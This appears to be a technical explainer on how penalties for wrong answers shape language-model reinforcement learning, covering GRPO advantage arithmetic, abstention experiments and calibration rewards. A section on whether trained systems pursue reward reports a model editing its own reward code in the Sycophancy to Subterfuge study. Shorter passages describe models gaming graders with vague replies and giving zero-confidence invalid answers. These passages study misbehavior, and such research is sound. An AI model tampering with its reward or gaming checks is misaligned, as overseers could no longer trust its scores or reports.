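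Moving the cutoff alone produces the same kind of trade-off. In *Screening for Periodontitis Using Blood Biomarkers and Demographic Data*, the model found 91% of the people with gum disease at a cutoff of 30%, and 58% of the people it flagged had the disease. At a cutoff of 70%, it found only 32% of the people with gum disease, but 78% of those it flagged had it.

Class weights don't always push a classifier in the expected direction. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder*, a study of adults in Indian informal settlements, gave extra weight to the rarer class, which should have caught more cases and raised more false alarms. Instead, for poor wellbeing, the share of cases caught fell from 97.7% to 95.5%, and the share of correct flags rose from 47.8% to 60.0%. But for insomnia, the share of correct flags fell from 80.5% to 73.8%.

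Giving a class more weight can help a classifier find more of its members without lowering the share of its labels that are correct. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses for identifying cell types, averaging over nine settings. A loss that gave rare types more weight found 5.4 percentage points more of the rare cells than the ordinary loss, and the share of rare-type labels that were correct rose by 3.1 points. Results for the common types varied little between losses, so the weighted loss seems to have improved discrimination for the rare types. A loss that adjusted the scores by class found about as many additional rare cells, but a smaller share of its rare-type labels were correct than with any of the other five losses.

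## How a penalty changes a language model during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a penalty acts on the scores that a grader gives a language model's own answers, whereas class weights act on labelled examples. The training program then uses the scores to update the model's weights, and a common way of doing this cancels much of the effect of the penalty's size.

### One update, step by step

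Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question. One update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a question. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question, and many later experiments use eight.
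2. A grader scores each answer, for example 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. The program changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An advantage further from zero causes a larger change.

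The program also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a long solution ends with a wrong answer, the update makes its correct steps less likely along with the mistaken one.

### When every answer is right or wrong

Suppose the reference service's model has to answer a question, and six of its eight sampled answers are correct. With L = 1, the mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866. Each correct answer is 0.5 above the mean, so its advantage is +0.577. Each wrong answer is 1.5 below the mean, so its advantage is −1.732.

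With L = 100, the mean falls to −24.25 and the standard deviation rises to 43.7. Correct answers are 25.25 above the mean and wrong answers 75.75 below it. Dividing by 43.7 gives +0.577 and −1.732 again, so a penalty a hundred times as large produces the same update.

The size of the penalty cancels because the standard deviation and each score's distance from the mean are both proportional to the gap between the two scores, which is 1 + L. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the formula for scores of 1 and 0. If a share p of the answers is correct, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, so the formula holds for every penalty.

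| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

How strongly training discourages a wrong answer thus depends on how rare wrong answers are in its group. If one of eight answers is wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65. If seven are wrong, each gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, each gets zero, even with a penalty of 100, because none scored below the mean.

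A penalty often does nothing on the questions that a model most consistently gets wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that a question's update is largest when its sampled answers split evenly between right and wrong, and zero when they all get the same score. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong about 66% of the time. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), easy questions contributed to 5.26 updates per training run on average, and a set of persistently hard ones to 2.14.

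Dividing within each group also removes differences in stakes between questions. The company might set L = 100 for questions about the load limits of lifts and L = 1 for questions about acronyms, but if the model has to answer, GRPO treats both kinds of mistake alike. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids a similar problem when training models to read details in photographs. It divides by one number for a whole batch of questions, because dividing within each group would cancel any factor that the group shares.

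### When the model can abstain

With three possible scores, the penalty no longer cancels completely. The table shows the advantages when the model gives four correct answers, two abstentions and two wrong answers.

| L | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.905 | −0.302 | −1.508 |
| 2 | +0.816 | 0 | −1.633 |
| 10 | +0.647 | +0.431 | −1.725 |
| 100 | +0.585 | +0.562 | −1.732 |
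| Without limit | +0.577 | +0.577 | −1.732 |

At L = 1, the mean score is 0.25. An abstention scores less than that, so the update discourages it. At L = 10, the mean score is −2, which is below the score for an abstention, so the update encourages abstention.

The change comes at L = 2, as decision theory would suggest. Four of the six attempted answers (67%) are correct, and a penalty of 2 gives a threshold t of 67%. In general, the update encourages abstention when the group's accuracy on attempted answers is below t. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) extends this result to training that also rewards abstention by ρ. The break-even accuracy is then (L + ρ)/(1 + L), so rewarding abstention raises the threshold even when wrong answers carry no penalty.

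With a very large penalty, however, the update still discourages wrong answers but barely favors a correct answer over "I don't know". The advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an abstention by 1.21 at L = 1, by 0.22 at L = 10 and by only 0.02 at L = 100, and the gap approaches zero as L grows without limit.

The penalty gives the model the same incentive as a reward of t points for abstaining. At L = 99, abstaining scores 0.99 points, only 0.01 less than a correct answer.

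The incentive to be correct disappears only in groups that contain a mistake. If a group has four correct answers and four abstentions, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each abstention has an advantage of −1, whatever the value of L. The model can therefore still learn to answer a question when none of its sampled answers are wrong.

GRPO also distorts the penalty when the model abstains almost all the time, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show. Suppose seven samples abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of L. On average, these updates encourage answering whenever the chance of being correct is above 50%, as if L were 1. With an intended penalty of 4.5, the threshold should have been 82%. (The larger concern in their paper is that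 penalties can lead a model to abstain constantly.)

Changing the score for abstention also changes the advantages of the other answers in the group, because they are all calculated from the same mean and standard deviation. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method that rewards abstention more on hard questions. Adding the extra reward directly to the score lowered the advantage of correct answers on those questions, where they were already rare. In a test, this reduced accuracy by 0.76% and improved a measure of abstention quality by only 0.15%.

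### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a version called Dr. GRPO, which still subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With six correct and two wrong answers, the advantages are +0.5 and −1.5 at L = 1, and +25.25 and −75.75 at L = 100. In the example with abstentions, the advantages for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers are +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25 at L = 1, and +3, +2 and −8 at L = 10. A correct answer's advantage is one point higher than an abstention's at every penalty.

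The size of the penalty now affects the weights, though partly just by making updates larger. Within each group, the advantages have the same proportions as before. If the model always has to answer and every question has the same penalty, raising L from 1 to 100 only makes each update about 50 times as large. A developer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate, the setting that controls how far the weights move. Updates that large could make training unstable, and lowering the learning rate to prevent this would undo the increase.

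Dropping the division makes a more lasting difference when groups or penalties vary. A mistake about a lift then has far more influence than one about an acronym. But at L = 100, groups that contain errors also have far more influence than groups that don't. In a group of four correct answers and four abstentions, each correct answer gets an advantage of only +0.5 and each abstention −0.5, compared with −75.5 for each mistake in the earlier example. The training signal that encourages the model to answer familiar questions could easily become negligible.

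Dr. GRPO also removes a division by the length of each answer. In the original method, this division spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones. This pushes the model toward longer wrong answers. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, removing both divisions made wrong answers substantially shorter.

Researchers disagree about whether dividing by the standard deviation is useful overall. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), dropping it added an average of 0.06 to a score for how faithfully a model expressed its uncertainty. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found that keeping it improved the mathematics performance of a model with 1.5 billion weights, but they could not detect a difference at 7 billion. They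 argue that the division helps by adjusting the size of each step to the question. Neither comparison varied the penalty for errors.

Developers can also keep the division but apply it to each part of the score separately. In *The Overthinker's DIET*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied a penalty for long answers. When they added it to the correctness score before dividing, the penalty was too weak on questions of medium difficulty and too strong on those the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. They solved this by calculating separate advantages for correctness and length, then combining the two with the weight they wanted. The same distortion should affect any penalty added this way, such as one for invented references.

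### Errors that never appear in a sample

Whatever the formula, an update directly penalises only the answers that the model sampled. Suppose the model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that this answer appears in a group of eight samples is about 0.8%, yet users who ask the question 10,000 times should see it about ten times. Raising the penalty L from 1 to 100 doesn't change that chance. Sampling 64 answers would increase it to about 6%, but would take eight times the computation.

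An update can reduce errors that weren't in the sampled answers, because the same weights produce many different answers. Penalizing one invented birthday may make the model less likely to invent others. But the developer can't assume this will happen, especially for errors unlike those the model made on the training questions.

One response is to produce the missing errors deliberately. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write mathematical solutions that looked sound but reached wrong answers, then trained other models to prefer correct solutions to these. For one model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, this improved results on seven sets of questions by 2.03% on average. Of the methods they compared for using wrong solutions, only this one improved on reinforcement learning for all three models tested. The method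 compares pairs of answers instead of putting a penalty in a score, so the results show that finding plausible errors is useful but give little evidence about how large a penalty should be.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 100%, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely. In the simplest case, the other answers gain in proportion to their current probabilities. The table shows three invented questions on which training cuts the probability of one wrong answer from 50% to 20%.

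| Other answers before training | Other answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Correct 30%, another wrong answer 20% | Correct 48%, another wrong answer 32% |
| Correct 5%, another wrong answer 45% | Correct 8%, another wrong answer 72% |
| Correct 10%, abstention 40% | Correct 16%, abstention 64% |

On the first question, the chance of an error falls from 70% to 52%. On the second, it falls only from 95% to 92%, because most of the probability moves to a different mistake. On the third, it falls from 50% to 20%, mainly because the model abstains more. Lowering the probability of one wrong answer by the same amount can lead to more correct answers, a different error or more abstention, depending on which other responses were already likely.

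A penalty makes a wrong answer less likely without identifying the right one. If the correct answer starts with almost no probability, penalising a few wrong answers won't make it common. Further samples may lead to penalties for the remaining wrong answers, but this works best when there are few plausible answers to eliminate, and an unknown birthday has 364 wrong dates.

### Training on penalties alone

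Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model can learn from penalties without any reward for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions per problem. One version learned only from its wrong solutions, each scored −1, and another only from its correct solutions, each scored +1. The table shows the share of problems each version solved in one attempt, and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts, on new problems from the same collection, MATH, and from a harder competition, AIME 2025.

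| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, one attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |

Training with penalties alone cut the share of MATH problems that the model failed on a single attempt from 36.8% to 24.3%, almost as much as GRPO did. Greater caution can't explain the improvement, because the scoring gave no credit for abstaining and the number of correct answers rose.

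The model seems to have had most of the knowledge before training. It could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems in at least one of 256 attempts both before and after training. Training mainly made it produce its correct solutions more often. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of the update, which moves probability towards alternatives that were already fairly likely. The update makes only small changes to tokens that already have nearly all the probability, such as those required by grammar, and it stops once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem.

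Learning only from correct solutions, by contrast, made the model concentrate on the solutions it had already found, so its results improved with one attempt but fell with 256.

Zhu and colleagues mainly tested Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, and performance declined noticeably when training on penalties alone continued for hundreds of steps. A version that also rewarded correct solutions, at a tenth the size of the penalty (equivalent to L = 10), avoided this decline and reached 76.6% on MATH. But the methods they compared it with differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a larger penalty.

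Penalties for wrong answers can also interfere with learning correct ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that the probability of a correct answer sometimes barely rises or even falls after training with GRPO, an effect it calls lazy likelihood displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tested whether the wrong answers were responsible by comparing normal GRPO with a version that ignored them, and concluded that including wrong answers can hold back the learning of correct ones. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), the problem is worst when the wrong answer closely resembles a correct one or when the model had considered the wrong answer unlikely.

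This happens because right and wrong solutions often share wording and many of the same steps, so penalizing a whole wrong solution also discourages the parts it shares with right ones. *ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the penalty on the parts of wrong solutions that most resembled correct ones inside the model. The table compares this method's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems with that of GRPO and of Zhu and colleagues' version, which combines large penalties with small rewards.

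| Model | GRPO | Large penalties, small rewards | Reduced penalty on shared parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

Increasing the weight of penalties improved accuracy in two of the three models, and targeting penalties more precisely improved it in all three. More precise targeting may therefore be more reliable than a larger penalty.

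### Learning from a cost without expecting it

Penalizing an output during training makes it less likely, whether or not anything in the model resembles the fear that the shocked rats showed. A bee tastes quinine while it is still at the flower, so the taste can change what it does next. A language model has already finished its answer when the grader scores it, and it normally can't react to the score because the score is used only to update the weights and doesn't appear in any text the model reads. The difference is only partial, since learning also changes the connections in an animal's brain, and animals can form habits without anticipating a result.

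After training with a penalty of L = 10, the model may just have a stronger tendency to write "I don't know" when it is unsure. It doesn't need to represent the penalty, expect it or mind it. If the developer then raises the penalty in the grader to 100, the model's answers stay the same until further updates change its weights.

A model could still learn to represent the penalty. Its pretraining text probably includes descriptions of reinforcement learning, and it may be able to work out what a grader rewards. Researchers disagree about whether training would then lead it to pursue high scores as a goal.

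### Whether trained systems pursue reward

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning won't by default produce a system that mainly values reward. In the training methods he had in mind, reward is a number that strengthens or weakens the computations that led to an action. These methods don't require the system to want reward, although the word "reward" suggests that it does.

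Turner gives the example of a person who trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. At those moments, the AI's computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the button press strengthens those computations. If the AI later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself. But on this account it has no particular reason to, because it would judge that plan by the goals it already has, and its training has never strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed.

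Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions by calculating their expected reward, would pursue reward because its designers defined it that way. But he argues that trained neural networks don't have this design, so anyone who expects them to seek reward needs to explain how training would produce that goal.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, offered such an explanation in a comment on the essay. Training selects for behaviour that scores well. Once a system understands the world well enough, it should score better by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by trying to do the task, so training should tend to favour the first approach. The two approaches lead to different behaviour where the grader makes mistakes. If the reference service's grader accepts confident but false answers about some topic, a model that predicts what the grader will accept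 will score higher than one that tries to be accurate.

The disagreement partly depends on whether training would produce the reward-seeking policy. Training changes a model in small steps and can strengthen only behavior that appears in the model's samples, so it cannot strengthen reasoning about the score if the model never does any. This is less of an obstacle for language models, because they were trained on text about graders and rewards and may sometimes reason about these unprompted. When such reasoning leads to a higher score, an update can make it more common.

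Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Their agent forms hypotheses about what causes its reward and plans to get more of it, so it may test whether interfering with the reward signal works as well as doing the task. Turner's argument mostly concerns systems that don't start out planning for reward, so the two positions conflict only if ordinary training eventually produces systems that do.

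In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could raise its score dishonestly, for example by flattering the user or altering a checklist. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, while a comparison model without this training never did so in 100,000. The training had clearly made the model more likely to interfere with its reward. However, the earlier tasks had all rewarded cheating, so the model may have learned a general habit of gaming tests without having reward as its goal.

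## Training experiments that penalise wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can change how often a model answers correctly and how often it abstains, even when errors carry no penalty. To find the effect of a penalty, researchers therefore need to compare a model trained with it to one trained without it, rather than just comparing a model before and after training.

### What training does without a penalty

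In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a right-or-wrong reward, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. They trained two models on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions from real web searches, and tested them on questions not used in training.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 6.0% of the questions before training and on none afterwards. Its correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 32.5% of the questions before training and on none afterwards. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%.

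The Llama model made fewer errors even when trained without a penalty for them, and it did not become more cautious. Its accuracy on biomedical questions also rose from 55.8% to 66.0%. The training probably made it better at recalling facts it already had, or at stating them in a form that the grader accepted. Qwen also answered more questions correctly, but it guessed at many that it used to decline.

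In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how models respond to mathematics problems that are unanswerable because information is missing or ambiguous. They found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models declined these problems by more than 80%, a side effect they call the hallucination tax. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data largely restored that rate, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

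A negative score for errors doesn't preserve abstention if abstentions get the same score. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else. Adding one point to each score and then halving it gives 1 and 0, so the penalty L is zero. Abstention almost disappeared, as decision theory predicts.

### Logic puzzles at six penalties

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 for wrong answers, and kept almost everything else the same. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation. They used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the penalty affected the updates.

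The puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model was given statements from five to seven inhabitants, such as "Henry is a knave", and had to work out which inhabitants were knights and which were knaves. It was trained on 80,000 puzzles and tested on 10,000 new ones. The instructions allowed it to say "I don't know" but didn't mention the penalty.

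Without a penalty, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and about 15% wrong, and almost never abstained. With a penalty of L = 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, which leaves about 3% wrong, though the paper elsewhere reports a wrong-answer rate below 2% for every penalty of 1 or more. With L = 10, fewer than 1% of its answers were wrong, but it abstained on about a third of the puzzles and so got about two thirds right. With L = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

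The number of correct answers fell as the penalty rose, so the model made fewer errors because it answered fewer puzzles. Compared with no penalty, L = 1 reduced wrong answers by about 12 per 100 puzzles and correct answers by about 6. Raising L from 1 to 10 reduced wrong answers by only two or three more per 100 puzzles and correct answers by about 11 more.

Except at the highest penalties, the penalised models declined to answer roughly 5 to 15% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones, although the prompt did not label puzzles by difficulty.

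In the model trained with L = 10, abstention rose sharply and then fell. The model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of 312, but only about 10% by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the penalty hadn't destroyed the model's ability to solve puzzles. Early in training, the model was probably too unreliable to gain points by answering, since the threshold t at this penalty is 91%. As it improved, its few remaining attempts began to earn points. If each sample had a 3% chance of being an attempt, about a fifth of the groups of eight would still have contained at least one.

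The model trained with L = 20 never recovered from constant abstention, which scores zero. Under the same penalty of 20, the L = 10 model would have scored 56 points per 100 puzzles. The harsher penalty probably stopped the L = 20 model from attempting puzzles before it had become good at them.

On some puzzles, a higher penalty also led the model to do less work. The L = 10 model sometimes began with the same reasoning as the unpenalised model, then gave up before reaching the solution. It abstained in 72% of its attempts at one puzzle that the unpenalised model always solved. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% mentioned time or effort, for example "This is taking too long."

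This may be partly because a reply that exceeded 4,096 tokens, or that the program couldn't read, lost an extra L/2 points, so a higher L also discouraged long reasoning. At the start of training, about 90% of the replies to hard puzzles reached the limit. The run without a penalty also used slightly different settings to keep its replies readable.

### Competition mathematics

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of the MATH collection. This time the instructions also stated the penalty that applied in training. The table shows the results on 2,538 problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

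| L | Correct | Unanswered | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

The share of mathematics problems the model solved fell at every step, from 88.5% to 62.9%, even though its accuracy when answering rose steadily.

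The smallest penalty brought most of the benefit. Raising L from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and correct ones by only 0.9. About a quarter of the reduction in errors came from a drop in replies that the program couldn't read, which counted as wrong. These fell from 1.6% to 0.2% of the total. This helps users who need a readable answer, but it doesn't reflect more knowledge or more caution.

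Raising L from 1 to 5 achieved little. On these averages, with a penalty of 5, the model trained with L = 5 would score 55.7 points per 100 problems, compared with 56.4 for the model trained with L = 1. The difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that training matched the model to the intended penalty only loosely. With a penalty of 10, the model trained with L = 10 was clearly better than the others.

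Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the abstentions were justified by testing the model trained without a penalty on the problems that each model usually declined. It solved 88.5% of all the problems but only 33.6% of those that the L = 1 model declined, so the L = 1 model had mostly declined problems that were hard for this kind of model. As noted earlier, it solved 75.2% of those that the L = 10 model declined.

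The researchers chose the best version of each model using the same problems that they report results on, so all the figures may make the models look slightly better than they are.

### Trying again after an abstention

A system can also retry questions that the model declines. Mohamadi and colleagues reran the L = 1 model on each puzzle it declined, for up to 64 attempts in total, and accepted its first answer. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. The model trained without a penalty got 88% right when they took its most common answer from many attempts.

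In this experiment, combining the penalty with extra computation produced more correct answers and fewer errors than training without a penalty. The penalised model had learned to recognise failed attempts, so the operator could decide when another attempt was worthwhile.

In mathematics, the penalty mainly reduced computation. With up to 16 attempts, the L = 1 model solved 90.3% of the problems and needed 1.4 attempts on average. The model without a penalty solved 91.1% by majority vote but needed all 16 attempts for every problem.

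### Medical questions

Puzzles and mathematics mostly test reasoning, whereas medical questions also depend on facts that the model may never have learned. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, most of them short tests of recall. They then tested it on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient at length. The instructions again stated the penalty, although they found that stating a penalty without training on it had almost no effect.

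| L | Correct | Unanswered | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 24.4% | 32.8% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 74.0% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 85.7% |

With L = 10, the model abstained on 99.5% of the questions. Its caution clearly carried over to the unfamiliar format, but the trade-off was much worse than in mathematics. The L = 5 model gave hardly any wrong answers because it rarely answered. Under the penalty used in its training, it would score only about 0.8 points per 100 questions, barely more than a model that always abstained.

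The difference between subjects is what decision theory would predict. In mathematics, the model was right most of the time and could identify a small group of problems it often got wrong. The medical model was wrong almost half the time and had few answers it could rely on, so a high penalty left little to gain from answering.

### Factual questions with a reward of +1, 0 or −1

Wei and colleagues used a method they call TruthRL to train models to answer factual questions, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so L = 1. The training questions came from CRAG, a collection that includes web pages where a model can look for answers. Another language model graded the replies.

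With the web pages available, TruthRL reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The training improved the model's answers, but the penalty doesn't appear to have improved its knowledge or its reading of sources, because a version that scored both abstentions and errors at −1 reached 60.3% correct. Compared with that version, penalising only errors led to fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones.

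Wei and colleagues also tried other scores for abstention, which amount to different values of L. For example, scores of +1 for a correct answer, +0.5 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer are equivalent to L = 3. Subtracting 0.5 from each score gives 0.5, 0 and −1.5, and doubling these gives 1, 0 and −3.

| Score for abstaining | L | Correct | Unanswered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
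| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The pattern is the same as in mathematics. Raising L from 0 to 1 prevented 20 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 4 correct ones. Raising it from 1 to 3 prevented fewer than 4 more wrong answers and lost about 6 correct ones.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a score of zero for abstention works best, but they judge this by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is equivalent to setting L = 1. If they subtracted three points for each wrong answer, the version trained with L = 3 would score higher.

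The loss of correct answers was larger when the models had to answer from memory. Across CRAG and three other sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 12.9% wrong and 18.6% correct with TruthRL, compared with 70.6% wrong and 28.6% correct when it was trained with abstentions also scoring −1. It had averaged 22.7% correct before training, so TruthRL reduced its share of correct answers.

The outcome also depended on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model grader with a program that applied fixed rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. Such a program tends to reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but the program accepts only half of its correct answers. The model's apparent accuracy is then 35%, below the 50% needed at L = 1, so training should teach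 it to abstain.

### How training can get stuck on "I don't know"

A model can also learn to abstain constantly when the grader is reliable. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions with the TruthRL reward, abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell. In the run with 64 questions per update, the smallest number they tried, the model soon abstained on every question, which they call the abstention trap.

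It develops in four steps:

1. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions, because the model rarely gets those questions right.
2. In such a group, the update makes abstention more likely. A smaller penalty would push just as hard, because GRPO's division cancels its size.
3. The same weights control the model's replies to all questions, so it also starts to abstain on questions that it could have answered.
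4. Once all the samples in every group are abstentions, the scores no longer change the model, so it has no way back.

Before training, the model answered 38.7% of questions correctly and 55.3% wrongly, which would have scored about −17 points per 100 questions at L = 1. Abstaining on every question was a quick way to raise that score to zero. A run that avoided complete collapse did better, scoring 23 with 34.9% correct and 11.5% wrong.

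*KARL* rewards abstention only on questions the model seems unable to answer. If at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, a correct answer scores +1, while errors and abstentions both score −1. If none is correct, an abstention scores +1 and an error scores −1.

During the first half of training, half of the questions use the ordinary right-or-wrong reward instead. For those questions, groups that contain only errors and abstentions produce no update, which gives the model time to improve its answers before it learns to abstain. The table compares the results on Natural Questions.

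| Reward | Llama correct | Llama wrong | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 56.3% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 24.2% |

Compared with the models before training, KARL increased correct answers by 4.0 percentage points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen and greatly reduced errors. But KARL's penalty still led to far fewer correct answers than the right-or-wrong reward did.

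KARL also led to more errors than the fixed reward. At L = 1, it scored higher than the fixed reward with Llama (26 points per 100 questions against 23) but lower with Qwen (2 against 7). Gao and colleagues judge KARL better for both models, using a reliability score that gives more credit for answering. KARL treats a question as answerable even if seven of the eight sampled answers were wrong, so it suits a service that can tolerate some errors.

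After two changes to the method, the trained model rarely or never abstained. When all the questions used the right-or-wrong reward for the first half of training, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because its samples contained no abstentions for the later reward to strengthen. When the training questions were so easy that the original model got about 90% of them right, the trained model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

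Gao and colleagues also found that when a language model alone decided whether each reply was correct, wrong or an abstention, training encouraged vague replies that could avoid the penalty. The grader could count a vague reply as correct if it happened to include the right answer and as an abstention if it didn't. To prevent this, the researchers first searched each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only replies without them to the grader.

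### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, which leaves the decision to rely on the answer to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward for this called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its score is

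c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0.2, the scores are 0.36 and −0.04. The cost of an error thus grows with the confidence that the model states.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the average score is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p. That average is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model scores higher by finding better answers as well as by stating its confidence accurately.

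*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the squared penalty is useful because it can never exceed one point, whereas a logarithmic penalty has no limit. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, even if the model stated its confidence accurately. The model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would score zero.

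In a toy prediction task that Damani and colleagues designed, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy perfectly because both were zero. The model trained with the squared penalty got 34.4% of its predictions right, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 0.02 on average.

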